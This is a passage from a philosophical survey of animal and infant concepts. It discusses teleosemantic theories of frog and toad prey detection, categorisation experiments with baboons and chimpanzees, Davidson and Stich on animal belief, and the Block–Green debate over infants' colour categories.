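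Another of Ewert's results makes it less likely that the toad recognises worms as worms. Toads snap at the front end of a moving black stripe on a white background, where a worm's head would be. If the stripe is white and the background black, they snap at the back end and usually miss. Ewert explains that the toad aims at the place where the light dims, which is the front of a black stripe and the back of a white one.

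### A fly, a small dark thing or food

In a frog's natural surroundings, most small dark moving things are insects, and most of these insects are good to eat. Philosophers have therefore proposed several contents for the state that makes a frog snap. On some of these proposals, but not others, a frog makes an error if it snaps at a lead pellet thrown past it.

| What the state represents | A live fly | Meat on a string | A thrown pellet |
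|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | accurate | error | error |
| A small dark moving thing | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Frog food | accurate | accurate | error |

Lettvin and colleagues remark that a dangled bit of meat can fool a frog. Since meat is food and dangling makes it move, the remark makes best sense if the frog mistakes the meat for a live insect.

The frog's case is an example of what Fodor calls the disjunction problem. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory of mental representation, illustrates the problem with a cat called Graycat. Suppose a mental symbol represents whatever causes it. If Graycat sometimes causes my symbol for dogs, the symbol must represent dogs-or-Graycat, so it is accurate when Graycat causes it. By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents flies-or-pellets, so the frog is never wrong.

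Teleological theories try to explain how a representation can be wrong by appealing to biological function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and this explains why animals still have hearts. A heart that stops still has this function but fails to perform it, and a representation could fail in a similar way. The difficulty is that we can usually describe a function in more than one way.

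Dretske's example is a kind of bacterium that can live only where there is no oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it line it up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards magnetic north, so a bacterium that swims north along it goes down, away from the oxygen near the surface. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere have reversed magnets. If someone moves one of these to the North Atlantic, it swims up and dies. If the magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, this bacterium has misrepresented its surroundings. If their function is only to indicate the direction of the field, it has represented the field correctly.

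Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, settles such questions by looking at the system that uses the state. *Adaptational Role*, a later chapter of the book that contains *Covariance II*, illustrates her theory with the dance of honeybees. The direction of the dance corresponds to the direction of flowers, and the bees that watch it fly off that way. Bees have this system because it led their ancestors to flowers often enough. The dance therefore represents flowers in that direction. The bees also needed a route without predators, but Millikan counts this as a background condition. The chapter compares the flowers to the length of a pendulum and the absence of predators to the absence of air resistance. We can work out how a pendulum would swing without air resistance, but it makes no sense to ask how it would swing without a length.

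The systems that use the frog's state are those that move its tongue and digest what it catches. They helped the frog's ancestors survive when the catch was nourishing, so on Millikan's rule the state represents frog food. Snapping at the pellet or at a poisonous fly is therefore an error. Most snaps could be errors, because the theory requires only that the successful ones explain why frogs still have the system.

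Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), looks instead at the system that produces the state. An eye can respond to size, darkness, shape and movement, but not to whether something is digestible. Neander holds that a perceptual state represents the features that the system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. For the frog, these are roughly being small, dark and moving. A pellet has all three, so the frog makes no error when it snaps at one.

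Neander's rule still allows for mistakes. The toads whose pretectal region Ewert had damaged struck at anti-worms, which lack the pattern of movement that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to. These strikes are errors on her view, but they would be accurate if states represented whatever caused them.

### Whether natural selection can settle the matter

Fodor objected in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that selection cannot distinguish between descriptions that always applied to the same things. Suppose that every small dark moving thing in the ponds where frogs evolved was a fly, and that every fly was good to eat. Frogs would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring whether they snapped at flies, at small dark moving things or at food, so the history of selection is compatible with all three contents.

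A common reply uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. Sober describes a toy with holes that let only small balls fall to the bottom. If all the small balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Likewise, flies may always have been dark, but they kept frogs alive because they were nourishing.

This answers Fodor's claim that selection treats all the descriptions alike, but does not settle which content the frog's state has. Darkness and movement explain why the frog's detector fired at the fly, and nourishment explains why the frog that ate it survived. All of these belong to the causal history that left frogs with this detector. Neander bases content on the darkness and movement, while Millikan bases it on the nourishment. Neander's choice suits physiology, since Ewert can explain how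 a toad's brain distinguishes worms from anti-worms without mentioning nutrition. Millikan's choice suits an explanation of why such a brain is useful to a toad.

Dretske tried to justify the richer kind of content for creatures more complex than his bacterium. Suppose the bacterium also had a temperature sensor, and changed course in response to either the sensor or its magnets. Warm water is usually near the surface, so both would help it avoid oxygen. The state that makes it change course would not correlate with the magnetic field alone or with temperature alone. If the creature could also learn to use new signs, there would be no fixed list of signs for the state to represent. Dretske concluded that the state would represent the direction of oxygen-free water.

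Toads can learn in something like this way. Ewert reports that toads fed by hand lose their usual selectivity and start striking at things they would otherwise ignore or avoid. When researchers inactivated a part of the forebrain involved in learning, the original selectivity returned. So no fixed list of shapes matches the toad's state over its lifetime, and Dretske's argument would favour the content "food". *Covariance III*, the chapter on Dretske in the same book, objects that this argument does not depend on function, since Dretske rejects the narrower contents only because the state does not reliably correlate with them. The argument also gives no way to decide between mice and shrews, or between worms and stripes, if both cause the same state.

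Fodor's solution does not appeal to evolution. He says that shrews cause my symbol for mice only because mice cause it, but mice would still cause it if I learned to tell the two apart, so the symbol represents mice. The same test supports the view that the frog's state represents "small dark moving thing". Flies set off the state because they are small, dark and moving, and if flies turned white, other small dark moving things would still set it off. The test gives this result only if we imagine each connection being broken in the right way, and *Covariance II* criticises Fodor for needing one rule for mice and another for shrews in his example.

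Nobody has given a decisive reason to base content on only one part of the frog's causal history. The frog represents things as food on Millikan's view but not on Neander's. Millikan's view therefore implies that an animal can represent things as food even if they all look the same to it.

### Biological success and accuracy

Burge rejects the assumption that we can derive what a state represents from its biological function. In *Origins of Objectivity* he argues that biological success is practical, because it consists in helping an animal survive and reproduce. A perception succeeds by being accurate, and an inaccurate state can be very useful.

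Suppose that running away for no reason costs a frog 1 unit of energy, and that staying put when there is a predator costs it 100. If the probability of a predator is *p*, running away has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1 and staying has an expected cost of *p* × 100. The frog does better to run whenever

*p* > 1/101,

which is slightly less than 1 per cent. A frog that followed this rule exactly might run from ninety falling leaves for every heron. Its alarm system would be working as well as it could, but if each alarm represented the presence of a predator, nearly all the alarms would be false.

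A teleological theorist can accept the arithmetic, since Millikan allows a state to be false most of the time. Burge's objection is that facts about usefulness do not explain why the state can be true or false at all. In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) says that the earliest states in a visual system correlate with features of the world and have the function of doing so, but are not by nature accurate or inaccurate. On his account, a state is a perception only if it belongs to a system with perceptual constancies, such as size constancy.

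The frog's optic fibres respond to visual angle, so by Burge's test they do not perceive size. Ewert's team moved squares around toads at different distances. In toads that could move freely, cells in the tectum, part of the midbrain, responded to the square's actual size, while cells in the eye responded to its visual angle. In toads immobilised with drugs, both kinds of cell responded to visual angle. If Burge's test is right, toads can perceive things as having a certain size, but this does not show whether they can also perceive them as food.

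According to Block, Burge allows that there may be visual attributives for biologically important properties such as food, danger and shelter. In his reply to Block, Burge mentions a generic banana shape that could lead someone to attribute the property of being an edible body. He holds that vision can represent something as edible only through its shape, movement or similar features, so a creature that sees things as food must also see them as having shapes. Evidence that an animal responds to a thing's shape therefore doesn't rule out that it also represents the thing as food.

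To distinguish the two, Burge looks for conditions in which one attribution stops and the other continues. Someone who learns that a pattern is not a face stops representing it as one, but she still sees the pattern. A toad that sees worms as food should likewise be able to see a worm's shape without treating it as food. Ewert found that a toad repeatedly shown the same worm-like object stopped trying to catch it, yet could respond fully to another object of the same size with different markings. Toads can therefore distinguish a worm-like object they ignore from one they try to catch, but this is weak evidence that they see the second as food, because they may just have got used to the first.

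### Baboons that sort objects and photographs

Bovet and Vauclair (1998), in *Functional categorization of objects and of their pictures in baboons*, trained four baboons to respond one way to a single food and another way to a single non-food object. They then presented 80 other objects, 40 of them food. The baboons transferred what they had learned to the new objects quickly and well.

The baboons could have sorted the two training objects by many rules, for example by colour if the food was yellow and the other object black. A rule like that would have failed on a varied set of foods, so the results suggest that the baboons already grouped foods together and learned only which response went with which group. But they may have sorted the objects by how much they wanted them. Ruling this out would require testing them with foods they dislike or after a large meal.

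Bovet and Vauclair also trained two of the baboons with photographs of one food and one other object, and then showed them photographs of objects from the first experiment. Both baboons did well with cut-out photographs, but only one could sort photographs that included a background. The baboons could not have relied on the smell or texture of the food, because all the pictures were paper.

A baboon that sorts a photograph of a banana with foods might mistake the photograph for a banana, or it might recognize that the photograph looks like one. In *Behavioural responses to photographs by pictorially naive baboons*, Parron, Call and Fagot (2008) studied 55 baboons that had never seen a picture. They trained the baboons to take a slice of banana instead of a pebble, then offered them photographs. The baboons preferred a photograph of banana to a real pebble or a photograph of one, and they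 often ate the banana photograph. They could still tell real banana from its picture. Parron and colleagues suggest that the baboons confused the picture with the fruit but treated it as a poor example of banana. In preliminary tests with four gorillas and seven chimpanzees, only the gorillas ate the pictures.

A baboon that eats a photograph seems to have made a mistake, and this is easier to say of the baboon than of the frog. The baboon can detect a difference between the picture and the fruit but eats the picture anyway, so it is not responding simply because the picture has the one pattern that triggers its feeding. Eating the picture is evidence of a mistake only if the baboon represents it as food or as banana, because representing it only as yellowish and round would be correct. The baboon might instead chew things to find out whether they are food, in which case chewing the photograph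 would not be a mistake, but that would not explain why it prefers the picture of banana to the picture of a pebble.

Baboons can also compare one object's category with another's. *Judgement of conceptual identity in monkeys* describes baboons that first judged whether two objects looked the same or different, and then whether two objects belonged to the same category, using two categories they had learned earlier. If the categories are food and non-food, an apple and a nut count as the same in the second task although they look different. An animal could not work out the right answer just by wanting the apple and the nut. It would have to compare its responses to the two objects, and then something in it stands for what they have in common.

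In *Categorization does not promote symmetry in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)*, twelve baboons learned to choose one label for 60 pictures of bears and another for 60 pictures of cars. The experimenters then reversed the task, giving the baboons a label and having them choose the matching picture. A person who knows that a sign goes with bears can do this at once, but the baboons chose correctly only slightly more often than chance. They seem to have learned the label mainly as a response to bears, and only to a slight degree as a sign that stands for bears.

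### Chimpanzees with signs for "food" and "tool"

In *Reference* (1980), Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees could use signs for categories. Sherman, Austin and Lana had all learned to use lexigrams, which are abstract symbols that stand for things such as particular foods. The experimenters taught them to label three foods with a lexigram for "food" and three inedible objects with a lexigram for "tool". All three learned this, but only Sherman and Austin could then label many other items correctly on the first attempt.

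Lana's failure shows that an animal can label six objects correctly without representing a category. She may have learned six separate pairings. Sherman and Austin must have learned something more general, since nobody had taught them what to do with the new items.

They could do this even when they saw only an item's lexigram. The lexigram for a food doesn't look or smell like food, and it need not look like the lexigram for any other food, so a chimpanzee that matches it to the symbol for "food" must be relying on what it has associated with the lexigram. Perhaps the lexigram for bread reminds Sherman of bread, and the thought of bread produces the same response in him as other foods do. Even then, he would have a response that all foods share, whatever they look like, and that he can have with no food in front of him. This is much closer to an explicit category representation than anything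 in the experiments on frogs, although the response might still be a feeling of appetite.

In another experiment, six chimpanzees used symbols for "same" and "different" to classify pairs of photographs of cats, chimpanzees, gorillas, tigers and fish. Their answers agreed with the experimenters' categories even though their rewards did not depend on the answers. This suggests that chimpanzees do not merely pick up their trainers' categories.

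Sherman and Austin also seem to report how they represent things, if any agreed sign can count as a report. Whether they believe anything remains in doubt.

### Davidson's argument that belief needs language

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he argues roughly as follows:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
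2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson supports the first premise with an example about surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket. I empty the pocket, find no coin and am surprised. According to Davidson, this surprise involves realising that my belief was false, which I can't do without the idea of a belief. He supports the second premise by arguing that we get the idea of a belief, as something that may be true or false, from interpreting what other people say.

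A baboon that bites a photograph of a banana may stop, drop it and leave the next photograph alone. Davidson can say that the baboon changed its behaviour without realising it had been wrong. The chimpanzee Sherman's signs for "food" and "tool" also don't amount to language in Davidson's sense, because a speaker must be able to interpret someone else as having said something true or false.

Roskies (2004), in *Enzo and Me*, replies that "the concept of belief" can mean different things. In some senses, having the concept does not, as an empirical matter, require language. In others, having beliefs does not require the concept. Roskies thinks the argument seems plausible only because it switches between these senses. For instance, a baboon might notice that something is not as it expected without having any idea of a state that can be true or false. If noticing this is enough for having the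 concept of belief, we have no reason to think the concept requires language. If it is not enough, Davidson's example does not show that a believer needs anything more. Roskies adds that Davidson's account of how language produces the concept of belief presupposes what it is meant to explain.

Young children also pose a problem for Davidson. Three-year-olds can say where their toys are, but most of them fail simple tests of whether they understand that another person has a false belief. Davidson could answer that they do not yet fully have beliefs, which is hard to accept, or that these tests demand too much, which weakens the requirement he wants to impose on animals. In *First thoughts*, Weiskopf calls it extreme to hold that only humans have concepts.

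### Stich on saying what an animal believes

Stephen Stich raised another difficulty in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979). When a dog digs where it has buried a bone, we say it believes a bone is there. But the dog doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons, and it might accept a plastic imitation. If a person knew so little about bones, we would hesitate to say that she had beliefs about *bones*. Substituting "meaty-tasting thing to chew" doesn't help, because the dog has no view about what counts as meat either. Stich argues that no description in our language gives the content of the dog's belief, which casts doubt on whether it has one.

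The same applies to a baboon that sorts foods. It may have no category that includes exactly the things we call "food", such as mustard and baking powder. People also know that food can be nourishing but disgusting.

The baboon's state may still have content. English may lack a word for its category, and an experimenter could find the category's boundaries by offering bitter fruit, fruit sealed in plastic or a familiar food dyed blue. After enough tests, the experimenter could describe the category in a long phrase. The phrase would use concepts that the baboon lacks, but a description of a belief does not have to match how the believer thinks of it. Stich could reply that this gives up the ordinary practice of reporting beliefs, in which the words after "believes that" are meant to show how the believer takes things to be. But that practice already allows for a good deal of difference between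 people, since a chemist and a toddler can both believe that there is salt on the table even though the chemist knows far more about what salt is.

Stich's argument is also about belief. If perception has nonconceptual content, a baboon could see something as edible, and so represent it as food, even if we could not say exactly what the baboon believes.

### Criteria for animal concepts

Davidson and Stich both ask for a great deal before they will credit an animal with a belief. Other philosophers have tried to say what an animal would have to do for us to credit it with a concept. Colin Allen, in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), proposes that we may reasonably attribute a concept of *X* to an animal if

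- it systematically discriminates some *X*s from some things that are not *X*s,
- it can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and
- it can learn to discriminate better because it detects them.

The condition about errors is a weaker version of Davidson's demand. The animal must be sensitive to the difference between how it has classified something and what the thing actually is, but it doesn't need language or a concept of belief.

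Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, in *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts* (2007), put more weight on flexible classification. They say an animal with a concept of red must be able to pick out red in different objects, and another property, such as shape, in the same red object. Which property it responds to must not depend only on what is in front of it. Its representation of red must also belong to at least a small network of representations, such as one that includes green as another colour. Neither proposal requires an animal to satisfy the generality constraint in full.

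Frogs and toads discriminate, and they are not as rigid as the stripe experiments may suggest. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997) study how the senses modify frog feeding, which an older description treated as a small number of fixed patterns. A toad that sees a worm behind a fence heads for a gap, and it tries to reach the worm directly only if it cannot fit through any gap. Its route depends on more than the worm. Ewert also found that toads are less ready to hunt in the mating season. None of this shows that a toad detects its own errors. The hand-fed toads did learn, but learning made them worse at telling prey from other things, the reverse of what Allen asks for. Nor is there evidence that a toad can classify the same worm in two ways. On this evidence, toads do not have a concept of food by either set of criteria.

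Baboons clearly satisfy Allen's condition about discrimination. The sorting experiments do not test whether they detect their own errors, because a baboon can learn from losing a reward without noticing its mistake. If an experimenter let a baboon decline difficult trials, and it declined mainly those it would have got wrong, this would be some evidence that it monitors its own classifications. The baboons do better by Newen and Bartels's criteria, because they could compare objects by their looks in one task and by their category in another. Two apples are the same in both tasks, while an apple and a nut are the same only in the second.

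Weiskopf's view of concepts supports counting the baboon's treatment of things as food as more than perception. He thinks a representation can have the form of a sensory image and still be part of a concept, if the animal can use it in many tasks and draw the right sort of inferences from it. The toad's prey detectors send signals to its jaw and tongue muscles, and we know of little else that the toad uses them for. A baboon can use what it has learned about food to choose what to eat, to sort photographs and perhaps to judge whether two objects are the same. But none of these tasks shows that it draws conclusions from the fact that something is food.

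The chimpanzees Sherman and Austin have the strongest claim to representing something as food. They could label the same item with its own lexigram or with the one for "food", they had "tool" as a contrasting category, and they could classify an item when neither it nor a picture of it was present, so they come close to satisfying Newen and Bartels's conditions. On Allen's proposal, we would also have to find out whether they notice when they have labelled a tool as a food, and whether noticing this helps them get better at telling the two apart.

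## Infants' colour categories and the case for categories without concepts

Infants cannot learn to label foods and tools as the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin did, so psychologists infer what infants represent from where they look and for how long. Block uses experiments of this kind to argue that infants see things as red or blue without using a concept of red or blue. His argument has two premises:

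1. Infants between 6 and 11 months old perceptually represent colour categories.
2. Infants of this age do not normally activate colour concepts when they see colours.

If both premises are true, perception can represent a category without using a concept of it. The second premise is compatible with infants having colour concepts, but Block argues that a concept cannot help determine what an infant's perception represents unless she activates it.

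He thinks perceptual representations of colour categories develop at 4 to 6 months and colour concepts from about 11 or 12 months. Children acquire concepts linked to colour words at about 3 years, often with difficulty. In 1980 Mabel Rice taught the words "red" and "green" to two- and three-year-olds who knew no colour words, and most needed over 1,000 trials. But slow word learning is poor evidence about concepts. Nancy Soja found that many two-year-olds who did no better than chance with colour words could still use colour to tell their own toy from the experimenter's.

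### What the older arguments leave open

Evans's argument about exact shades does not refute weak conceptualism, which requires concepts only for perceiving categories such as green. In *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, E. J. Green explains why other common arguments against conceptualism do not refute this weak version either. Arguments from simple animals show at most that a creature without concepts can perceive, and such a creature may perceive only specific shapes and shades.

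Another argument starts from the fact that perception has no equivalent of "not" or "or". Nobody sees a cup as not red, or as either red or green. If perceptions contained concepts, one might expect the concepts to combine in these ways, as they do in thought. Green answers that perception could use the concept *red* without using the concept *not*.

Some evidence also supports weak conceptualism. Eric Mandelbaum, who defends a version of this view, points out that people can tell what sort of object a picture shows when they see it for only 13 milliseconds before another image replaces it. If perception already contains the concept *dog*, thought can use it at once. Otherwise something must first translate the perception into concepts. Block's argument is important because, if it succeeds, it refutes weak conceptualism as well as the total kind.

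### Habituation and eye movements

The wavelength of light changes smoothly across a rainbow, but most people see rough bands of colour. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Two shades on either side of a boundary look more different than two shades that are objectively just as far apart but fall within one category.

To test whether infants categorise colours, experimenters show an infant the same colour repeatedly until its looking time drops, usually by half. They then show a new colour. Infants as young as 4 months look longer if the new colour belongs to a different category, but not if it is another shade in the same category. They can often tell two such shades apart when they see them side by side.

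Anna Franklin and her colleagues used a version of this method with infants aged 4 to 6 months and found five colour categories, roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Four of them may result from the way the early stages of visual processing compare red with green and yellow with blue. Colour words in many languages have similar boundaries, although many languages also have one word for green and blue, which infants separate.

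An infant in these experiments compares the new colour with her memory of the old one, so Green suggests that the categories may belong to working memory, the system that holds information for use in reasoning and other tasks. This would be a problem for Block, who thinks working memory is partly cognitive. The more colours adults have to remember, the more categories affect how they remember them.

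Block says that recognising a colour as new does not require working memory, because two briefer kinds of sensory memory are enough. But on his own account, one of these lasts a few hundred milliseconds at most, and the other is so fragile that seeing the next object can destroy it. It is not obvious that either could retain a colour from one trial to the next.

Another experiment by Franklin's group avoids the problem. They showed 4-month-olds a coloured patch on a background of a different colour but the same luminance. The infants moved their eyes to the patch faster when one was blue and the other green than when both belonged to the same category, although the researchers had tried to make the colours in each pair equally different. The infants could see both colours at once, so they had nothing to remember. Green accepts that this result is evidence about perception.

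### A stretched scale with no labels

Green first objects that greater sensitivity to differences across a boundary does not require an explicit category representation. He offers an alternative, the perceptual magnet hypothesis, on which vision shifts every shade slightly towards the nearest of a few focal shades, such as a typical green or blue.

Suppose the shades from green to blue have positions from 0 to 100, with focal green at 20, focal blue at 80 and the boundary at 50. Suppose also that vision moves each shade a quarter of the way towards the nearer focal shade. A shade at 44 is 24 from focal green, so it moves by 6 and ends up at 38.

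| Shade | Actual position | Perceived position |
|---|---|---|
| A typical green | 24 | 23 |
| A bluish green | 44 | 38 |
| A greenish blue | 64 | 68 |

The bluish green is actually 20 from each of the other two shades, but in perception it is 15 from the typical green and 30 from the greenish blue. An infant should therefore find a patch of bluish green faster on the greenish blue background than on the typical green one, as Franklin's infants did. Yet perception has only given each shade a position on a scale. Nothing in it represents green in general, since even the two greens have different positions.

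The rule in this example sorts the shades into two groups before it moves them, but a smoother version needs no sorting. The light that reaches the eye depends on both the surface and the illumination, so vision has to estimate a surface's colour partly from assumptions about which colours are likely. If it treats focal shades as the most likely and shades near the boundary as the least, its estimates will shift towards the focal shades. This shift can shrink gradually to zero at the boundary and then reverse, without any step that assigns a shade to a group.

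There is some evidence of such a pull in adults. Bae and colleagues showed people a coloured square and asked them to click on its shade on a colour wheel. Even when the square stayed in view, people's answers were biased towards shades that others had rated as the best examples of colour words. The bias was stronger when the square disappeared before they answered. The researchers explained this with a model that includes explicit categories, but said they could not rule out an explanation based only on assumptions about which hues are likely.

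Block thinks that vision represents the colour categories themselves, and that better discrimination across their boundaries is a sign of this. He appeals to the rainbow, where two points in the same band look slightly different in shade but also look the same colour. But a stretched scale would also produce bands, because it bunches shades together around the focal ones. We may then call the bunched shades "the same colour" because we have a word for them.

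Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, likewise points out that a stretched scale can still be a scale of degrees, and adds that it is unsettled whether people perceive colour categorically at all. He suggests that better evidence might show that all the states on one side of a boundary have the same effects on later processing, which would give us some reason to say that they share a content, such as *red*. Franklin's experiments did not test whether the states have the same effects.

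Green claims only that the infant experiments fit the magnet hypothesis as well as they fit Block's. This leaves Block's first premise unproven. It also means that weak conceptualists, who agree with Block that perception explicitly represents categories, can no longer cite the infant experiments as support. The result helps Dretske, Heck and Gauker, who think we sort colours into categories only after perceiving them.

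### Objects that change colour behind a screen

Block's second premise rests mainly on experiments in which something happens out of sight. In 1999 Teresa Wilcox showed infants an object that passed behind a screen too narrow to hide two objects, and then either the same object or a different one came out the other side. As Block reports her results, infants of 4.5 months looked longer when a box went in and a ball came out. By 7.5 months they also looked longer when one kind of thing replaced another, such as a truck replacing a duck. They did not look longer when a green ball replaced a red one until they were 11.5 months old.

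Block takes this to mean that younger infants do not normally notice the colour change. By "noticing" he means classifying something in thought, which is more than attending to it. But he admits that this experiment probably does not involve working memory, because the object is completely hidden only for an instant. So even the infants' success with shape is poor evidence that they use concepts of shape.

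Block gets a better comparison from an experiment by Tremoulet, Leslie and Hall (2000) with 12-month-olds. An object came out from behind a screen and went back, and then a second object did the same. The two differed in either shape or colour. When the experimenters raised the screen, the infants saw either the two objects they should have expected or two identical ones. Infants looked longer at the identical pair if the original objects had differed in shape, but not if they had differed only in colour. Each object took 1 second to come out, stayed out for 2 seconds and took 1 second to return. An infant therefore had to remember the first object for about 4 seconds while watching the second, which Block thinks requires working memory.

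The infants in Wilcox's experiment responded to colour at 11.5 months, but those in Tremoulet's did not at 12 months, even though Block thinks colour concepts have started to develop by then. So infants can apparently fail such a task for reasons other than lacking colour concepts.

Block also cites a doctoral thesis by Jean-Rémy Hochmann (2010), in which 12-month-olds saw pairs of objects. When the two had the same shape, an attractive toy appeared on a particular side, and the infants learned to look there in advance. They showed no significant learning when the signal was matching colour. Block uses this against the suggestion that infants conceptualise colours but think of them as temporary, since they could have used even a temporary colour to predict where the toy would appear. He acknowledges that a failure to find an effect is weak evidence. The task also required infants to compare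 two colours, so an infant could have represented each colour correctly and still failed.

### Teaching infants that colour matters

Infants can start using colour much earlier if an experimenter makes it useful. Wilcox and Catherine Chapa showed infants someone pouring salt with a red container and pounding a peg with a green one. After two rounds of demonstrations, 9.5-month-olds looked longer when a red ball turned into a green one. Infants of 7.5 months did so after three rounds. Wilcox, Woods and Chapa (2008), in *Color–function categories that prime infants to use color information*, call the effect priming, a term that suggests the infants could already represent colour in the necessary way.

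Block replies that infants may notice colour only after training. He also suggests that the training may give them something like colour concepts that they use only in thought, without changing their perception. In infants younger than 9.5 months, training with red and green tended not to carry over to yellow and blue. This gives him some support, since an infant who had simply learned to attend to colour should have done better with the new pair.

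Jake Beck, reviewing Block's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks two or three demonstrations would be too few for infants to construct colour concepts from nothing. He also suggests that infants might have such concepts but not use them to keep track of objects, because they may be predisposed to rely on shape. We can easily tell objects apart in a black-and-white photograph, but it would be very hard by colour alone.

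Beck's point about the speed of learning supports the claim that infants have colour concepts, but Block's argument is compatible with that claim. Beck's explanation of why infants ignore colour is a stronger objection to Block, because an infant could use the concept *red* in seeing the ball and then ignore its colour when working out which ball has come out. Green makes the same point. This explanation would seem ad hoc without other evidence that infants have colour concepts, but Green thinks the training experiments provide some.

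### Noticing a change without being surprised

Green's second objection is that an infant's looking time does not settle what she has conceptualised. Suppose an infant does not look longer when a red ball comes out green. She may have used no colour concepts. She may also have conceptualised the first ball as red and the second as green without comparing them, or noticed the change but not thought it important, since things often seem to change colour when they move from light into shadow. Only the first explanation is a problem for weak conceptualism.

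He supports the objection with an experiment by Zsuzsa Kaldy and Erik Blaser (2009), which Block's book does not discuss. A change of shape may simply attract an infant's attention more than a change of colour, so Kaldy and Blaser first tried to make the two equally noticeable. They showed 9-month-olds pairs of objects and recorded which one each infant looked at first. They found a difference in shape and a difference in colour, between a yellow object and a redder one, that attracted first looks equally often.

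They then familiarised a new group of 9-month-olds, who had not been taught that colour was useful, with both objects in a pair. One of the objects moved behind a screen for 2 seconds, and when the screen was removed the infants saw either the same object or the other one. They looked longer when either the shape or the colour had changed. The effect of colour lasted for three trials, while that of shape faded after the first.

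Rebecca Woods and Wilcox (2010) used the narrow screen again, with 7.5-month-old infants. The infants looked longer when a ball changed in both colour and luminance, but not when it changed in only one. Green concludes that infants probably do conceptualise colours spontaneously, and that only some changes interest them enough to make them look longer.

Block says it would be no objection if colour were less salient to infants than shape, because that might explain why they normally lack colour concepts. But lower salience does not account for Kaldy and Blaser's result, in which infants below Block's age limit reacted to colour as strongly as to an equally salient shape. Block's publication list includes 2025 replies to Beck and Gross but no reply to Green's paper, which came out in December 2024.

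Block could still answer that Kaldy and Blaser's infants remembered the object's exact shade as part of an image, without using any concept. He allows in his book that working memory can hold unconceptualised perceptual information. An infant would only have to register a mismatch between the yellow she remembered and the redder colour she saw. This is a fair answer, but it weakens his own argument. If infants can form expectations about an object without concepts, then a failure to form an expectation about its colour doesn't show that concepts are missing.

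Green assumes for the sake of argument that infants' expectations are conceptual, since otherwise the experiments would not bear on the dispute. Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023) gives a reason to question that assumption. It argues that infants have six early systems of "core knowledge", which are automatic and unconscious and lie between perception and explicit concepts and beliefs. If one of these systems produces the expectations about hidden objects, looking times may be poor evidence about concepts in the sense relevant to the dispute.

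### From infants to adults

Block thinks adults keep the nonconceptual colour perception they had as infants. He cites a study by Hajonides and colleagues (2021), who recorded electrical activity from the scalps of adults looking at two coloured patches. They could work out a patch's colour best from signals at the back of the head, over the visual areas, 150 to 350 milliseconds after the patch appeared. Signals from the front of the head, where Block expects to find conceptual processing, were of little use.

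These signals may reflect each patch's exact hue, a possibility that both weak conceptualists and Block can accept. The study bears on their dispute only if the signals also reflect the hue's category. Firestone and Phillips (2023), reviewing Block's book in *Science*, warn more generally that it may be risky to draw conclusions about all vision from infants' colour vision.

### Cats and dogs

The same questions arise about kinds of object. In 1993 Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz showed infants of 3 to 4 months photographs of different cats, followed by a new cat next to a dog. The infants looked longer at the dog, so they treated the new cat as similar to the cats they had already seen. Quinn describes infants like these as forming "category representations".

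*On the evidence for prelinguistic concepts* explains such results by perceived similarity instead. A new cat looks more like the cats an infant has just seen than a dog does, and the infant can respond to this similarity without representing anything as a cat. This is Green's first objection applied to animal categories, and it fits Gauker's account of perceptions as marks in a similarity space.

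Another of Quinn's findings favours this explanation. Infants who had first seen a series of dogs did not show a comparable preference for a new cat. The order should not matter if infants had one label for cats and another for dogs, but it would if they were judging similarity, because the dogs in the photographs varied more than the cats. Suppose the cats' faces lie between 4 and 6 on some scale of shape and the dogs' between 3 and 10. Most dogs would then fall outside the range an infant has seen after a series of cats, while every cat would fall inside the range seen after a series of dogs.

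The psychologist Jean Mandler distinguishes perceptual categories of this sort, which group things by how they look, from concepts, which concern what kind of thing something is. She thinks infants form their first concepts by redescribing what they perceive in a simpler form. She and Laraine McDonough tested for concepts by looking at what infants infer. An experimenter gave a toy dog a drink from a cup, then handed 14-month-olds the cup with another animal and a vehicle. The infants tended to give the drink to the animal, even if it did not look much like the dog.

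This is better evidence for concepts than looking times are, because the infant uses the category to decide what to do with something new. An infant could prefer to look at a dog after a series of cats without using the category in this way. But the infants in Mandler's experiment were 10 months older than Quinn's, and the category they used was *animal*, which is much broader than *cat* or *dog*.

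### When infants count a duck and a truck as two things

Susan Carey, whose work on concepts Block often relies on, asked when infants can represent kinds such as *cup* or *duck* and use them to work out how many objects there are. In an experiment with Fei Xu (1996), a toy duck came out from one side of a screen and went back, and then a toy truck did the same on the other side. The experimenters then removed the screen to show either both toys, as an adult would expect, or only one. Infants of 12 months looked longer when there was only one, but 10-month-olds generally did not, unless they had earlier seen both toys at the same time.

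Ten-month-olds can see the difference between a duck and a truck. Carey concluded that they represent each toy as an object but do not yet use the kinds *duck* and *truck* to decide whether the two toys are the same object. If we apply Block's reasoning about colour, we should say that they see the duck without activating the concept *duck*. Green's reasoning suggests we should instead ask whether they had the concept but failed to use it for counting.

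The result also complicates Block's contrast between colour and kind. He says that infants can use kind in tasks with screens long before they can use colour. But Xu and Carey's infants succeeded with kind at about the age when Wilcox's infants first responded to colour. Wilcox's infants responded to a change of kind at 7.5 months, but her task was easier because the screen was too narrow to hide two objects and the infants had less to remember. The age at which infants seem to acquire a concept therefore depends a good deal on the task, for kinds as well as colours.

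### Category patterns in the brain at two months

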